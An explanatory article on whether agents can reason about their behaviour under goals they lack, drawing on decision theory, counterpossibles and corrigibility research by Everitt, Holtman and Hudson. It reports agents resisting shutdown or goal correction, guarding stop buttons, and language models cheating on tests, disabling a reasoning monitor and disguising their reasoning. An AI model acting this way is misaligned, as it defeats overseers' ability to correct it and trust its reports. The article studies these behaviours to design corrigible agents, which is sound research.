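# Can an agent coherently work out what it would do under goals it does not have?

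## The question and a worked example

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a chess program. Agents often consider what would happen if they acted differently, and sometimes they need to work out how they would act if their goal were different. A program may have to state what it would do if its designers removed a penalty from its objective, just as a person may wonder which job they would choose if money did not matter. Philosophers of language have studied the form of such questions, and decision theorists have studied agents that know their own workings. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs by rewarding them, build agents whose goals other people can edit. It remains disputed whether an agent's question about what it would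 do under a different goal has an answer.

### A robot and a flower bed

A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a garden. Its goal is to maximise U = R − λP. R is the reward for the delivery, which grows with speed, and P measures damage on the way. The weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily damage counts, and here λ = 1. The penalty term is −λP.

| Option | R | P | U = R − P |
|---|---|---|---|
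| Shortcut through the flower bed | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Path around it | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes the path. A robot that maximised R alone would pick the shortcut, with 10 against 7 and 0.

The example is based on one in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), where an agent hurrying from A to B would break a vase on the shortest route, and a penalty added to the task reward makes the detour the better choice. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the general form as the designer's reward minus λ times a measure of how far the world has moved from some baseline. Training of current language-model agents uses similar sums. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) add a weighted penalty for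 every step that shows the agent something it has already seen in the same episode, which discourages it from repeating a failed action.

In the garden, the robot's best choice depends on the weight λ. It does best by taking the shortcut if λ is below 3/7, taking the path if λ is between 3/7 and 7, and not moving if λ is above 7. Something like the last case happens in real training. *RLVP* (2026), which sets out rules for penalising agents, reports that a penalty without a task reward reduced task success to zero in every run.

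### Four things the question can mean

The question "What would I do without the penalty?" looks easy to a reader, who can ignore the P column and pick the largest R. For the robot, the question is ambiguous, and its possible meanings have different answers.

The robot may be asking about a procedure. Suppose it contains a routine that takes in a goal and a list of options and returns the option with the highest score. The routine returns "path" when given U and "shortcut" when given R, and anyone who runs it can check this. The notation in Hudson (2025), *Corrigibility Transformation*, fits this meaning well. A policy is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation, and Hudson writes a separate optimal policy for every goal the agent could have. The robot, which has goal U, would then be asking about the optimal policy for R.

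A robot that identifies itself with its program has a stranger question to answer. Its program, penalty included, returns "path" on these numbers, and the robot must ask what would follow if that same program returned "shortcut". That would require 7 − 1 to be smaller than 10 − 8, which is arithmetically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, raise the general difficulty that a deterministic program will select exactly one action, so it is unclear what supposing another amounts to. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, points out that the impossibility depends on how one picks out the program. "My decision algorithm" can name the particular function the robot runs, whose outputs are mathematical facts, or it can mean whichever function the robot would be running,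 which could have been a different one.

The question may instead be what a robot would do if its makers had built or trained it without the penalty. For a hand-written program, the answer is probably "shortcut" again. For a trained one, finding out takes an experiment, and the result can be hard to predict by just deleting the penalty from the formula on paper. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares language models trained to write formal descriptions of work processes, with and without a penalty for invalid output, holding everything else constant. Llama 3.1 8B behaved much the same either way, because its earlier training had already made invalid output rare. Without the penalty, Qwen 2.5 14B learned to produce the same simple template for every input, however complicated.

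Finally, the robot may want to know how much R it could obtain if it tried, which here is 10. Attainable utility preservation, one of the methods Lindner and colleagues review, already uses quantities of this kind. It measures how well an agent could do on a range of goals and penalises actions that reduce this ability. The amount the robot could obtain can differ from what its own routine would achieve. If the routine only considers paved routes, it returns "path" even when given R and collects 7, although crossing the flower bed would yield 10.

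### Goals, policies and source code

You can't tell from an agent's behaviour which of these answers applies to it, or even whether it has a goal that anyone could edit. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, note that any policy is optimal for some goal, namely the goal that gives the maximum score for following that policy. For example, three robots might always take the path. The first computes R − P, the second has "take the path" as its entire goal, and the third has no goal, only a stored instruction. Their policies in this garden are identical, but their source code (the text of the program that carries out the policy) differs, and only the first has a penalty to remove.

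An agent that can read its own source code faces a further complication. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast a video-game player, who stands outside the game and treats it as a function from button presses to pictures, with an embedded agent, which is inside the world it is trying to change. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, is made of the same sort of parts, and can reason about itself. A robot with a map of the garden resembles the player. If the map also includes the robot's own computer and program, the robot can predict its choice before making it, and "suppose I take the shortcut" may then contradict something it knows.

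### How philosophers evaluate an ordinary "if"

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be so if something that is not the case were the case, such as "If the battery had been flat, the parcel would have arrived late." The best-known way of evaluating counterfactuals goes back to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. It ranks all the complete ways things could have been, which philosophers call possible worlds, by their similarity to the actual world. A counterfactual is true if and only if its "then" clause holds in all the most similar worlds where its "if" clause is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) writes this with a selection function f, which takes the actual world w and a supposition p and returns f(w, p), the most similar worlds where p is true. For the flat battery, these are worlds where the garden, the parcel and the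 laws of physics are as they actually are, and the robot sits in its shed. A world where a passing stranger delivers the parcel on time is too dissimilar to count. This method also explains how adding to the "if" clause can change whether a counterfactual is true. The robot would take the shortcut if there were no penalty, but not if there were no penalty and a high fence stood round the flower bed.

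Whether a counterfactual is true then depends on what counts as similar. Lewis at first relied on the everyday notion of overall resemblance, but Kit Fine's objection showed that this fails. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, yet a world where the wiring fails and nothing happens resembles ours far more than one destroyed by nuclear war. Lewis then proposed ranking worlds first by whether they avoid large violations of the laws of nature, then by how much of their history matches ours exactly, and then by whether they avoid even small violations. Resemblance in particular facts comes last and counts for little or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists cases that this ranking still gets wrong.

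On Lewis's ranking, the closest worlds match ours until just before the delivery, when some small change sets λ to zero. In those worlds, the robot has its actual training and an edited goal. Someone investigating the training itself would rank worlds differently, and in their closest worlds the robot never had the penalty. Closest-world semantics allows both rankings, so it doesn't by itself settle which one to use.

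It is less helpful for the supposition that this very program returns "shortcut". A counterfactual whose "if" clause could not be true is called a counterpossible. 7 − 1 is not smaller than 10 − 8 in any possible world, so the selection function returns an empty set of worlds, and any "then" clause holds throughout an empty set. It therefore counts as true both that the flowers would have died and that they would have survived.

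### Why an agent might need the answer

One use of such answers is to tell an operator what a safeguard is preventing. The robot could report that without the penalty it would take the shortcut, gaining 3 units of R but causing 7 more units of damage. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes the reverse, explaining an agent's behaviour by asking which other goal would have led it to choose a different action. The robot would take the shortcut under any λ below 3/7, so the operator learns that halving the weight on damage would still leave the flowers standing.

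Some penalties compare what an agent does with what it would have done under other instructions. An agent with such a penalty must work out what it would have done under those instructions before it can calculate its own score.

An agent also needs to predict what it would do under a different goal when someone proposes changing its goal. Suppose someone offers to delete the robot's penalty term. The robot must predict that it would then take the shortcut, and judge that outcome by some standard. Under its present goal, the shortcut is worth 2 and the path 6, so the robot would lose 4 units by accepting the change. Under the new goal, the shortcut is worth 10 and the path 7, so the change looks like a gain. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of the modification and evaluates them with its current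 utility function. This keeps the robot from adopting a new goal just because it is easier to satisfy, but it also gives the robot a reason, worth 4 units, to obstruct an engineer who wants to remove the penalty for good reasons. Hudson therefore looks for corrigible goals, which give the agent no incentive to resist correction or shutdown.

Asking what one would do under different goals also helps in predicting agents unlike oneself. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built game-playing agents around a neural network that takes a goal as one of its inputs. To interpret its partner's moves, an agent runs its own network from the partner's position and searches for the goal that makes those moves most likely. In a coin-collecting game where both players' rewards depended on two hidden colours, these agents clearly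 outscored the alternatives that did not infer the partner's goal. The method works, and it requires the agent to run its own procedure under a goal it does not have. Its success is weaker evidence about partners who choose in a quite different way, and Raileanu and colleagues offer the method only as a first approximation.

### What a coherent answer requires

An agent can coherently work out what it would do under other goals only if there is a definite answer. If we add a second route with R = 10, the table no longer determines what an R-maximiser would do until someone specifies how it breaks ties. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) raises a larger problem by arguing that claims about how a particular agent would have behaved in another setting are meaningful only relative to a reference population of similar agents about which something is already known. This problem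 is most serious for an observer who has to infer the behaviour from outside. Someone who can run the robot's routine on R does not need a population, but must have settled that the question is about that routine.

The agent must also be able to work out the answer, and it may fail to even when a definite answer exists. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, show this for a change of information, which is simpler than a change of goal. They gave language models yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and asked what the model would have decided had it not known the person's race and gender. The true answer can be found by deleting those details and giving the case to a fresh copy of the model. GPT-4.1's ordinary decisions differed from its blinded ones by 3.85 on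 average, on a logarithmic scale of odds. When the model tried to estimate its blinded decisions, its estimates differed from them by 9.24. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models predict their own conduct no better when asked about themselves than when asked about capable AI agents in general. Checking an estimate is harder for a change of goal, because a copy with a different goal is harder to make than a copy with a shorter prompt, at least where training has spread the goal through the network's weights.

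The answer also has to hold up when it is used. If the robot reports that it would cut through the flower bed and the operator then puts up a fence, the report is out of date, but this is harmless because it was true of the garden it described. Problems arise when the answer influences the choice it is about. A robot whose reward depends on its own forecast has a motive to give whichever forecast earns the most reward. Even without such a reward, self-knowledge can mislead an agent. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that searches for proofs about its own choice ends up taking a five-dollar bill over a ten.

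## The view that the agent is asking about a program with another goal

On the simplest view, a robot that wonders what it would do without its penalty is asking about a routine, A, that returns "path" for U and "shortcut" for R. The robot is running A(U) and wants to know the value of A(R). That value is definite even while the robot is computing A(U), just as 17 × 3 is 51 while a calculator is working out 5 × 5.

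The robot can find this out without supposing anything impossible, because it leaves A(U) unchanged and runs the same routine on a different input. Similarly, a chess program choosing a move for White works out what it would play as Black, whose goal is the opposite of White's, and no contradiction results. The agent in the five-and-ten problem gets into trouble because it reasons from assumptions about the output of the computation it is still running. But A(R) is a separate computation, which the robot can finish before choosing its own action.

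The necessary rule for breaking ties can be part of A itself. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) defines the operator that picks the best policy so that it always returns the same one when several are equally good. If A instead breaks ties at random, A(R) is a probability distribution over actions, which is just as definite.

The situation must also be held fixed, and Hudson's notation expresses this more exactly than English does. A state has two parts, the agent's goal and everything else. If s_G is a state in which the agent has goal G, then s_G′ is the same state with the goal changed to G′. The robot is in s_U and asks what it would do in s_R, with the same parcel, flowers and people watching.

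The best action under R can also depend on whether and how the robot's goal will change later. If engineers were going to restore the penalty tomorrow, an R-maximiser might hurry to finish tomorrow's deliveries today, so A(R) would depend partly on A(U). Hudson allows for this by defining the optimal policies for all goals together, so that each is optimal given the others.

### Which function "my algorithm" picks out

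A critic can reply that this changes the subject, because the robot asked about itself, and it is A(U). Kocurek answers a version of this objection that arises for functional decision theory (FDT), the theory that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's own decision function. An agent following FDT considers what would happen if its algorithm returned each possible action. But the algorithm returns only one, so it looks mathematically impossible for it to return any of the others.

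The phrase "my decision algorithm" has two readings. Read *de re*, it refers to the particular function the agent runs. Read *de dicto*, it refers to whichever function the agent would be running. Similarly, the number eight could not have been nine, but the number of planets could have been nine. Read de dicto, "if my algorithm returned 'shortcut'" describes a possible situation.

Kocurek argues that the de dicto reading gives FDT's supporters the verdicts they want. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take it along with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. In worlds where the agent's algorithm, whatever it is in that world, picks only the closed box, the predictor has very probably foreseen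 this and filled the box. FDT can therefore recommend taking only the closed box without supposing anything impossible. The de dicto reading also suits people better, since hardly anyone knows which function describes their own decisions.

Kocurek also gives a condition under which this escape fails, called Counterfactual Robustness. Write d for the function the agent actually runs and D for whichever function it would be running. The condition is

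P(D = d ‖ D returns a) = P(D = d ‖ d returns a) = 1,

where the double bar means "on the supposition that". An agent that satisfies it is certain that it would still be running the very same function if its algorithm returned a different action. Given some modest further assumptions, the two readings then coincide and the impossibility returns. People rarely satisfy the condition. Kocurek imagines exceptions, such as a patient who has discovered their algorithm through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or a theorist so convinced of a decision theory that they are certain they would follow it whatever it recommended. The condition is more plausible for artificial agents that can read their own source code.

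This concession is less of a problem for questions about goals than one might expect. By reading its code, the robot learns which function it actually runs, but Counterfactual Robustness concerns the function it would run in the worlds it is supposing. The robot can be certain that it is running A(U) and equally certain that it would have been running A(R) if its makers had loaded R. These are different functions, since they return different outputs for this garden, so Counterfactual Robustness is false for a supposed change of goal, however well the robot knows itself. This escape fails if the robot holds its whole program fixed, including the penalty, and supposes that this program returned "shortcut". The robot then needs a semantics for impossible suppositions.

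A question about goals is also more specific than a question about outputs. "Suppose my algorithm returned 'shortcut'" fits a robot with no penalty, a robot with λ = 0.4, and a robot built to trample flowers, even though the three would behave differently in another garden. "Suppose my goal were R" fits only the robot with no penalty.

### Predicting a successor with another goal

Anyone who argues that intelligent agents will protect their goals assumes that questions like this have answers. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent will want its future self to keep its present goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if something keeps pursuing it. Like the robot that considered deleting its penalty, such an agent has to predict what it would do with another goal.

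Everitt and colleagues make the prediction explicit. In their model, every action both does something in the world and chooses the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent's successor then acts on that function. The agent has to put a value on this successor, and Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of doing so. All have the form Q(a) = E(u + γV), the expected utility of the next step plus the value of everything after it, discounted by a factor γ below 1.

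- A *hedonistic* agent takes u from the goal it will have after the change.
- An *ignorant* agent takes u from its present goal, and calculates V as if its present policy would go on making the choices.
- A *realistic* agent takes u from its present goal, and calculates V from the policy its successor will actually follow.

Suppose the delivery robot has one more parcel to carry across the garden, and someone offers to delete its penalty term first.

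| Agent | Expects the altered robot to take | Scores that trip by | Value of accepting | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the shortcut | R | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | the path | U | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | the shortcut | U | 2 | 6 |

The hedonistic robot accepts, and would accept even if it wrongly expected to take the path, which is worth 7 under R. The ignorant robot is indifferent because it answers "What would I do under R?" incorrectly. Only the realistic robot refuses, because it answers that question correctly and judges the answer by its current goal.

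Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess player that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can type a command instead of a move to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent types the command, since a score of 1 at every future step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. A realistic agent sees that its successor would value every move equally and would therefore play worse chess, so it keeps its goal.

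They prove a general result for each agent. For hedonistic agents, always switching to the constant function is an optimal policy in every situation. For ignorant agents, self-modification never changes the value they calculate, so they may damage themselves at any moment, seeing no reason not to. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it gives itself serves the original goal as well as the first would have. This guarantee covers only the situations the agent actually reaches.

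*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent evaluating its future this way will not choose to modify its utility function, assuming it changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption, so their result holds however the agent breaks ties.

These theorems show that an agent can use predictions about itself with another goal at every step of an endless future without contradiction. They are not evidence that a real agent would predict correctly, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what its modifications will do. They list relaxing this assumption as the next step for research. They also found a limit on which successors the agent can ask about. A policy is a function that returns actions, and each action in the model names a next policy. There are always more such functions than actions, so some policies have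 no name. The agent can still consider any successor whose program it could write down, which is probably all that an engineer would want.

A realistic agent still has a reason to obstruct engineers who want to replace its badly written goal, and better self-prediction would only make its resistance better informed. Two designs try to remove this resistance by using the same kind of prediction differently.

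### Planning in a world that differs from the real one

Holtman describes an agent with two models. The *learning world* is the real environment in which the agent acts and collects observations. The *planning world* is a model the agent builds from those observations, and it contains a hypothetical agent that maximises a reward function R. At each step, the real agent works out the best policy for the planning world and takes the action that policy specifies. An ordinary agent's planning world is the best available forecast of the real one. In what Holtman calls counterfactual planning, the designers deliberately make the planning world inaccurate.

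In the case of an emergency stop button, pressing the button in the learning world puts the machine into a mode where it does nothing. In the planning world, people can press the button, but nothing happens when they do. A plan made for that world therefore doesn't include guarding the button. The real machine follows this plan, so it doesn't guard the button either, and it stops when someone presses it. Holtman adds a timer, plus an interlock that halts the machine if the utility it expects in the planning world rises above a ceiling, which could mean that it has suddenly become much more powerful.

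Holtman argues that expecting a clever enough machine to remove the interlocks because they keep it from getting more R confuses two agents. Only the agent in the planning world has the reward function R. The real machine does whatever that other agent would do. One can still say that the real machine's goal is to do what its own program prescribes, but every policy is optimal for some goal of that kind. Holtman's reply is correct for a machine that implements the definition, but it is less reassuring about a trained system that implements it only roughly.

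Holtman's machine answers a question about another agent at every step without having to represent itself answering. It could learn to predict its own policy from its records of what it did in each past situation, but Holtman leaves any such self-model out of the planning worlds.

Another design deals directly with changes of goal. People can send the machine improved reward functions through an input terminal, which currently holds a function that counts new paperclips. In this step, the machine can either make 10 paperclips or type in a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 whatever happens. An ordinary planner expects at most 10 + 10γ from making paperclips and γ × 10^10000 from typing, so it types in the new function. It would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning.

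Holtman's remedy is to make the planning world score every future step by the function currently in the terminal. Typing in the enormous function then doesn't change the score of later steps, and it results in 10 fewer paperclips. The machine works out what an agent would do if its reward function never changed, and acts on the answer, even though its own reward function may change at the next step. When the function does change, the machine builds a new planning world that scores steps by the new one.

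Holtman acknowledges that the design can fail. The machine is indifferent to the terminal's signal but not to its metal, which could be made into more paperclips, so Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping cheaper scrap nearby. A planner that counts paperclips might also consider threatening people until they help it. If its model of those people is accurate, it may predict that threats work better once it has blocked the stop button, which would again give it a reason to block the button. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, the people in a planning world like this ended up attacking the agent because their input terminal did not work, which had odd effects on what the agent then did in the real world.

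None of these failures arises because the hypothetical question lacks an answer. The coercive planner, for instance, may have correctly worked out what the other agent would do, but it fails because the machine then does the same thing.

### A reward defined by another goal

Hudson makes the goal part of the state so that the method can also work for an agent that knows it exists and knows its goal can change. The *corrigibility transformation* turns a goal G into a new goal, G_C. An agent with G_C should do the same work as an agent with G while accepting changes sent through channels its designers have approved for that purpose.

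In Hudson's example, an agent walking to a target tile must cross another tile where it may receive a shutdown request. A button off the route disables these requests. Suppose that reaching the target is worth U* = 10, that the detour to the button subtracts c = 1, and, for simplicity, that the agent always receives a request unless it has visited the button. An agent that must obey requests gets 0 by walking straight on and 9 by visiting the button first, so it visits the button. Rewarding it for shutting down creates the opposite problem. If shutdown is worth 11, the agent prefers it to reaching the target and will go out of its way to cause it.

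The transformation starts by giving the agent a way to refuse updates without lowering its score. Each action now has a version a₀, which refuses any update that arrives while the agent is acting, and a version a₁, which accepts it. An agent with goal G walks straight on, refuses the update, and scores the full 10. It no longer has any use for the button, because the detour would lower its score by 1.

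Hudson then changes the goal so that the agent has no wish to refuse either. The reward for an action under G_C is

R_C = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ if the agent accepts updates,
R_C = Q_G(s, a₀) if it refuses them.

Q_G(s, a₀) is the total discounted reward, measured by G, that the agent could expect if it took the action while refusing updates and then carried on. The agent receives this amount whether or not it actually refuses, so the small bonus δ makes accepting the better choice. G_C has a discount factor of zero, so the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and later rewards affect its choice only through Q_G.

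The phrase "and then carried on" leaves implicit a question about how the agent would behave under a different goal. After a refusal the agent would still have G_C, so a plain forecast would have it keep pursuing G_C. Hudson replaces that forecast with a policy π** (distinct from π*, the ordinary optimal policy). In each state, π** does what an agent with its goal in that state would do, except that where the goal is G_C, π** does what an agent with G would do. The reward for an agent with one goal therefore depends on what it would do with another. The substitution also prevents the definition from being circular, since the reward under G_C would otherwise depend on the best policy for G_C, which depends on the reward.

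With δ = 0.1, the four options come out as follows.

| Action | Value under G | Reward under G_C |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight on, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Walk straight on, accept shutdown | 0 | 10.1 |
| Visit the button, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Visit the button, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent walks straight on and lets itself be stopped. For an ideal maximiser, the size of δ makes no difference, because both accepting actions earn all of δ. The agent receives δ for being willing to accept a request, whether or not one comes, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

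### The theorem and its conditions

Hudson calls a goal *corrigible* if the agent's best actions would stay the same when its goal was guaranteed to survive every update sent through designated channels. An agent whose best actions would change cares whether updates take effect. A goal is *basic* if it places no value on which goal the agent has. Hudson proves that for every basic goal G, the transformed goal G_C is corrigible. This is because an agent with G_C ranks actions by Q_G(s, a₀) plus the bonus, and Q_G(s, a₀) describes what happens when the agent refuses updates. It doesn't depend on whether accepted updates would have taken effect, so guaranteeing the goal's survival doesn't change the ranking.

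The theorem's other half, about performance, also requires that two agents taking the same action in the same environment bring about the same results, whatever their goals. An agent with G_C then has an optimal policy that copies the work of an agent with G, and the two perform equally well by G's standard until the first update request. Under the same condition, no other corrigible goal leads to better performance by G. The condition fails if people can find out an agent's goal and treat the agent accordingly. Hudson expects such failures to favour corrigible agents, since people would be more willing to cooperate with them.

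The guarantee does not hold if the detour to the button carries no penalty (c = 0), because both accepting actions would then earn 10.1 and the agent might press the button. Hudson therefore advises setting up the update channel so that disrupting it always carries a penalty. The simple formula also assumes that refusing is best under G. That may be false when an update would improve the agent's abilities as well as change its goal, and in that case Hudson substitutes the better of the two versions of each action.

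A more practical worry is that the agent really can refuse. If training leaves it with a goal other than G_C, its designers have given it a way to ignore them without penalty.

Agents can also build other agents, and a corrigible agent is of little use if it replaces itself with an incorrigible one. Hudson extends the transformation to penalise actions that create incorrigible agents, which assumes that someone can list those actions in advance.

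### Two gridworlds and a prompt

Hudson tested the transformation in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of square tiles. In the first, the agent had to cross two tiles on its way to a target, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile sent its shutdown signal through a designated channel, and the agent could refuse that signal but not the other tile's. Each tile had a button that disabled it. The agent was meant to disable the tile that didn't use the designated channel, leave the other one alone, and accept shutdown if its signal came.

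Hudson compared five ways of training the agent, with 64 runs of each. Reaching the target earned 32 points, the small and large rewards for shutting down were 2 and 128, and δ was 8. These are the results when both tiles were active at the start.

| Training | Reached target | Disabled designated tile | Refused shutdown | Accepted shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 89.1% |
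| Standard | 87.5% | 10.9% | 78.1% | 6.3% |
| Small reward for shutdown | 85.9% | 10.9% | 78.1% | 6.3% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 85.9% | 10.9% | 75.0% | 9.4% |
| Refusal impossible | 48.4% | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |

The tile sent its signal only 90% of the time, so 89.1% is about as high as acceptance could go. Agents that could not refuse usually went for the button, as expected from comparing 0 with 9. When the designated tile was off, the transformed agents reached the target in every run, so their performance showed no sign of declining.

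The comparison with the large reward is weaker than it looks. An agent that earns 128 for shutting down and 32 for reaching the target should keep stepping back onto the tile until the signal comes. None of the agents learned to do this, so the 9.4% probably reflects the training more than the incentive.

These agents learned what refusing would earn them partly by doing it. Before the main training, Hudson put them through 512 episodes in which they took optimal routes and refused every shutdown. In later episodes, they could also learn about refusal when they had been willing to accept a shutdown, as long as no signal came, because the accepting and refusing versions of an action then have identical results. An agent without such experience would have had to work out Q_G by reasoning alone, which this experiment did not test.

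In the second gridworld, the agent earned a point for every fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it triggered an update with 90% probability. Accepting the update replaced the agent's policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. The agent was meant to pick fruit regardless of supervision and accept any resulting update. Hudson did 32 training runs and varied how many of the tiles held fruit.

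| Share of updates accepted | 60% of tiles | 40% of tiles | 20% of tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 97.7% | 98.2% | 95.0% |
| Large reward for updates | 96.4% | 88.0% | 74.4% |
| Standard | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.1% |

A large reward for updates did almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but fell behind as fruit became scarce. Agents that could not refuse learned to leave supervised fruit alone. In the densest world, they picked an average of 0.33 pieces of supervised fruit, compared with 7.82 for standard agents, and they also picked a third fewer pieces of ripe fruit.

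Hudson also tested the idea on language models, using only a prompt. He gave Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating on the tests, and warned them in the prompt that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected a plan to cheat. When told to pass the tests without getting caught and given a command that switched off the monitor, the models used the command 73.4% of the time. Hudson then told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to actually disable it. They used the command only 1.0% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still cheated on the tests about as often.

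The new prompt instructs a model to behave as it would in a situation it is not in, so the result bears on whether models can act on a hypothetical. The fall in disabling is poor evidence for that, because the prompt forbids disabling and the models may just have obeyed. The fall in disguised reasoning is more interesting, since both prompts included advice that disguise could help the models. But the new goal statement no longer mentioned getting caught, which may explain part of the fall. Nearly all of the fall also came from one model, Kimi-K2.5, which went from 46.6% to 0.2%. The other two had hardly disguised their reasoning under the old prompt.

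### A place for the goal

All of these constructions specify the goal separately. Everitt and colleagues let each action write a new utility function, Holtman's machine reads its reward function from a terminal, and Hudson makes the goal one component of the state. The delivery robot's goal is also specified separately, in the line of code that computes R − λP. Changing only that line produces the robot that the question is about.

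The networks in Hudson's own gridworlds had no such line, so Hudson had to train another network to find out how an agent would behave with a different reward. Hudson argues that the transformed rewards should encourage corrigible behaviour even in a system that nobody could usefully describe as optimising a goal, because training never reinforces giving up reward to avoid an update. That may be all a designer needs, but it doesn't give A(R) a meaning for a network in which nobody can tell which weights make up A and which make up the goal.

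## The view that the supposition is logically impossible

An agent can also lack a separate place for its goal because it counts the goal as part of itself. Suppose the delivery robot has read its source code and is certain of its contents. The penalty is a line of that code rather than an input that someone could swap. By "I" the robot means exactly this code, so a program without the penalty would be a different robot. When it asks what it would do without the penalty, it is asking how a program that contains that line would behave if the same program did not contain it. That condition cannot be true, so the question is a counterpossible.

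The problem goes away if any of these conditions fails. If the goal is an input, the robot can run A(R). If "I" means whichever program the machine runs, the machine could have run another one, which is the *de dicto* escape described above. A robot that doesn't know its code can use the same escape.

One might therefore advise the robot to mean something else by "I". Some decision theorists resist this advice because the same code can run in more than one place.

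### Why functional decision theory needs impossible suppositions

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe an agent and her psychological twin in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The two reason identically, but neither can affect the other. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what her own act would cause, so she defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) asks what would happen if the reasoning she shares with her twin ended in "cooperate". The twin would then cooperate too, so she cooperates.

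Her reasoning requires her to vary the function that she and her twin share. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT that avoids this by having the agent ask "What if I used a different decision function?", but they find that it fails in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function, d. If the agent imagines running another function, f, she must also imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like f, which again requires her to suppose that d returned something it does not return.

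Kocurek's approach avoids this problem when the predictor studies whatever program the agent runs, since a different program would have led to a different prediction. It helps less with a twin who shares the program by coincidence. Yudkowsky and Soares mention two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, one built by humans and one by aliens. If the human-built calculator had run a different program, the alien one would still have run the original one. Anyone who wants agents to cooperate with such distant twins needs the impossible supposition.

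Yudkowsky and Soares formalise it by adapting a standard method for causal reasoning. CDT represents the world as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, the agent cuts the arrows leading into the node for her act, sets that node's value, and recalculates everything downstream. An FDT agent does the same to a node that represents the output of her decision function. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, arrows lead from this node to both the agent's act and the prediction. Setting it to "take one box" gives an expected 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Setting it to "take both" gives 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent has to reason about her own output to do this, but the reasoning isn't circular, because she needs only a name for the output, not its value.

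Yudkowsky and Soares have no general way to draw the graph. Ideally, an operator called `true` would take any logical sentence and return the agent's probabilities on the supposition that the sentence held. They admit that they cannot define one, so they require someone to give the agent a graph of what depends on what. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. In a 2020 passage that Kocurek quotes, Levinstein and Soares conceded that FDT needs a more developed theory of counterpossibles to succeed. Soares and Fallenstein had been more doubtful in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), where they wrote that it was unclear whether any satisfactory method exists.

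Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This comparison fits an agent who has not yet worked out what she will do, but it fits less well once she can prove which option she will reject.

### The case for vacuism

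Vacuism is the view that every counterpossible (a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause) is trivially true, as the closest-world semantics of Stalnaker and Lewis implies. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, argues that vacuism follows from a more general assumption, that the truth of a counterfactual depends only on which of the possible worlds that satisfy its "if" clause also satisfy its "then" clause. No possible world satisfies an impossible "if" clause, so on this assumption all counterpossibles must have the same truth value. Since "If A were so, A would be so" should always be true, even when A is impossible, they must all be true.

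Lewis had a separate argument that a counterfactual is true whenever its "if" clause contradicts itself. A counterfactual ought to be true whenever its "if" clause logically implies its "then" clause, and a contradiction logically implies everything (the principle of explosion). "A and not A" implies A, and therefore "A or B" for any B. It also implies "not A", which rules out A, so B follows.

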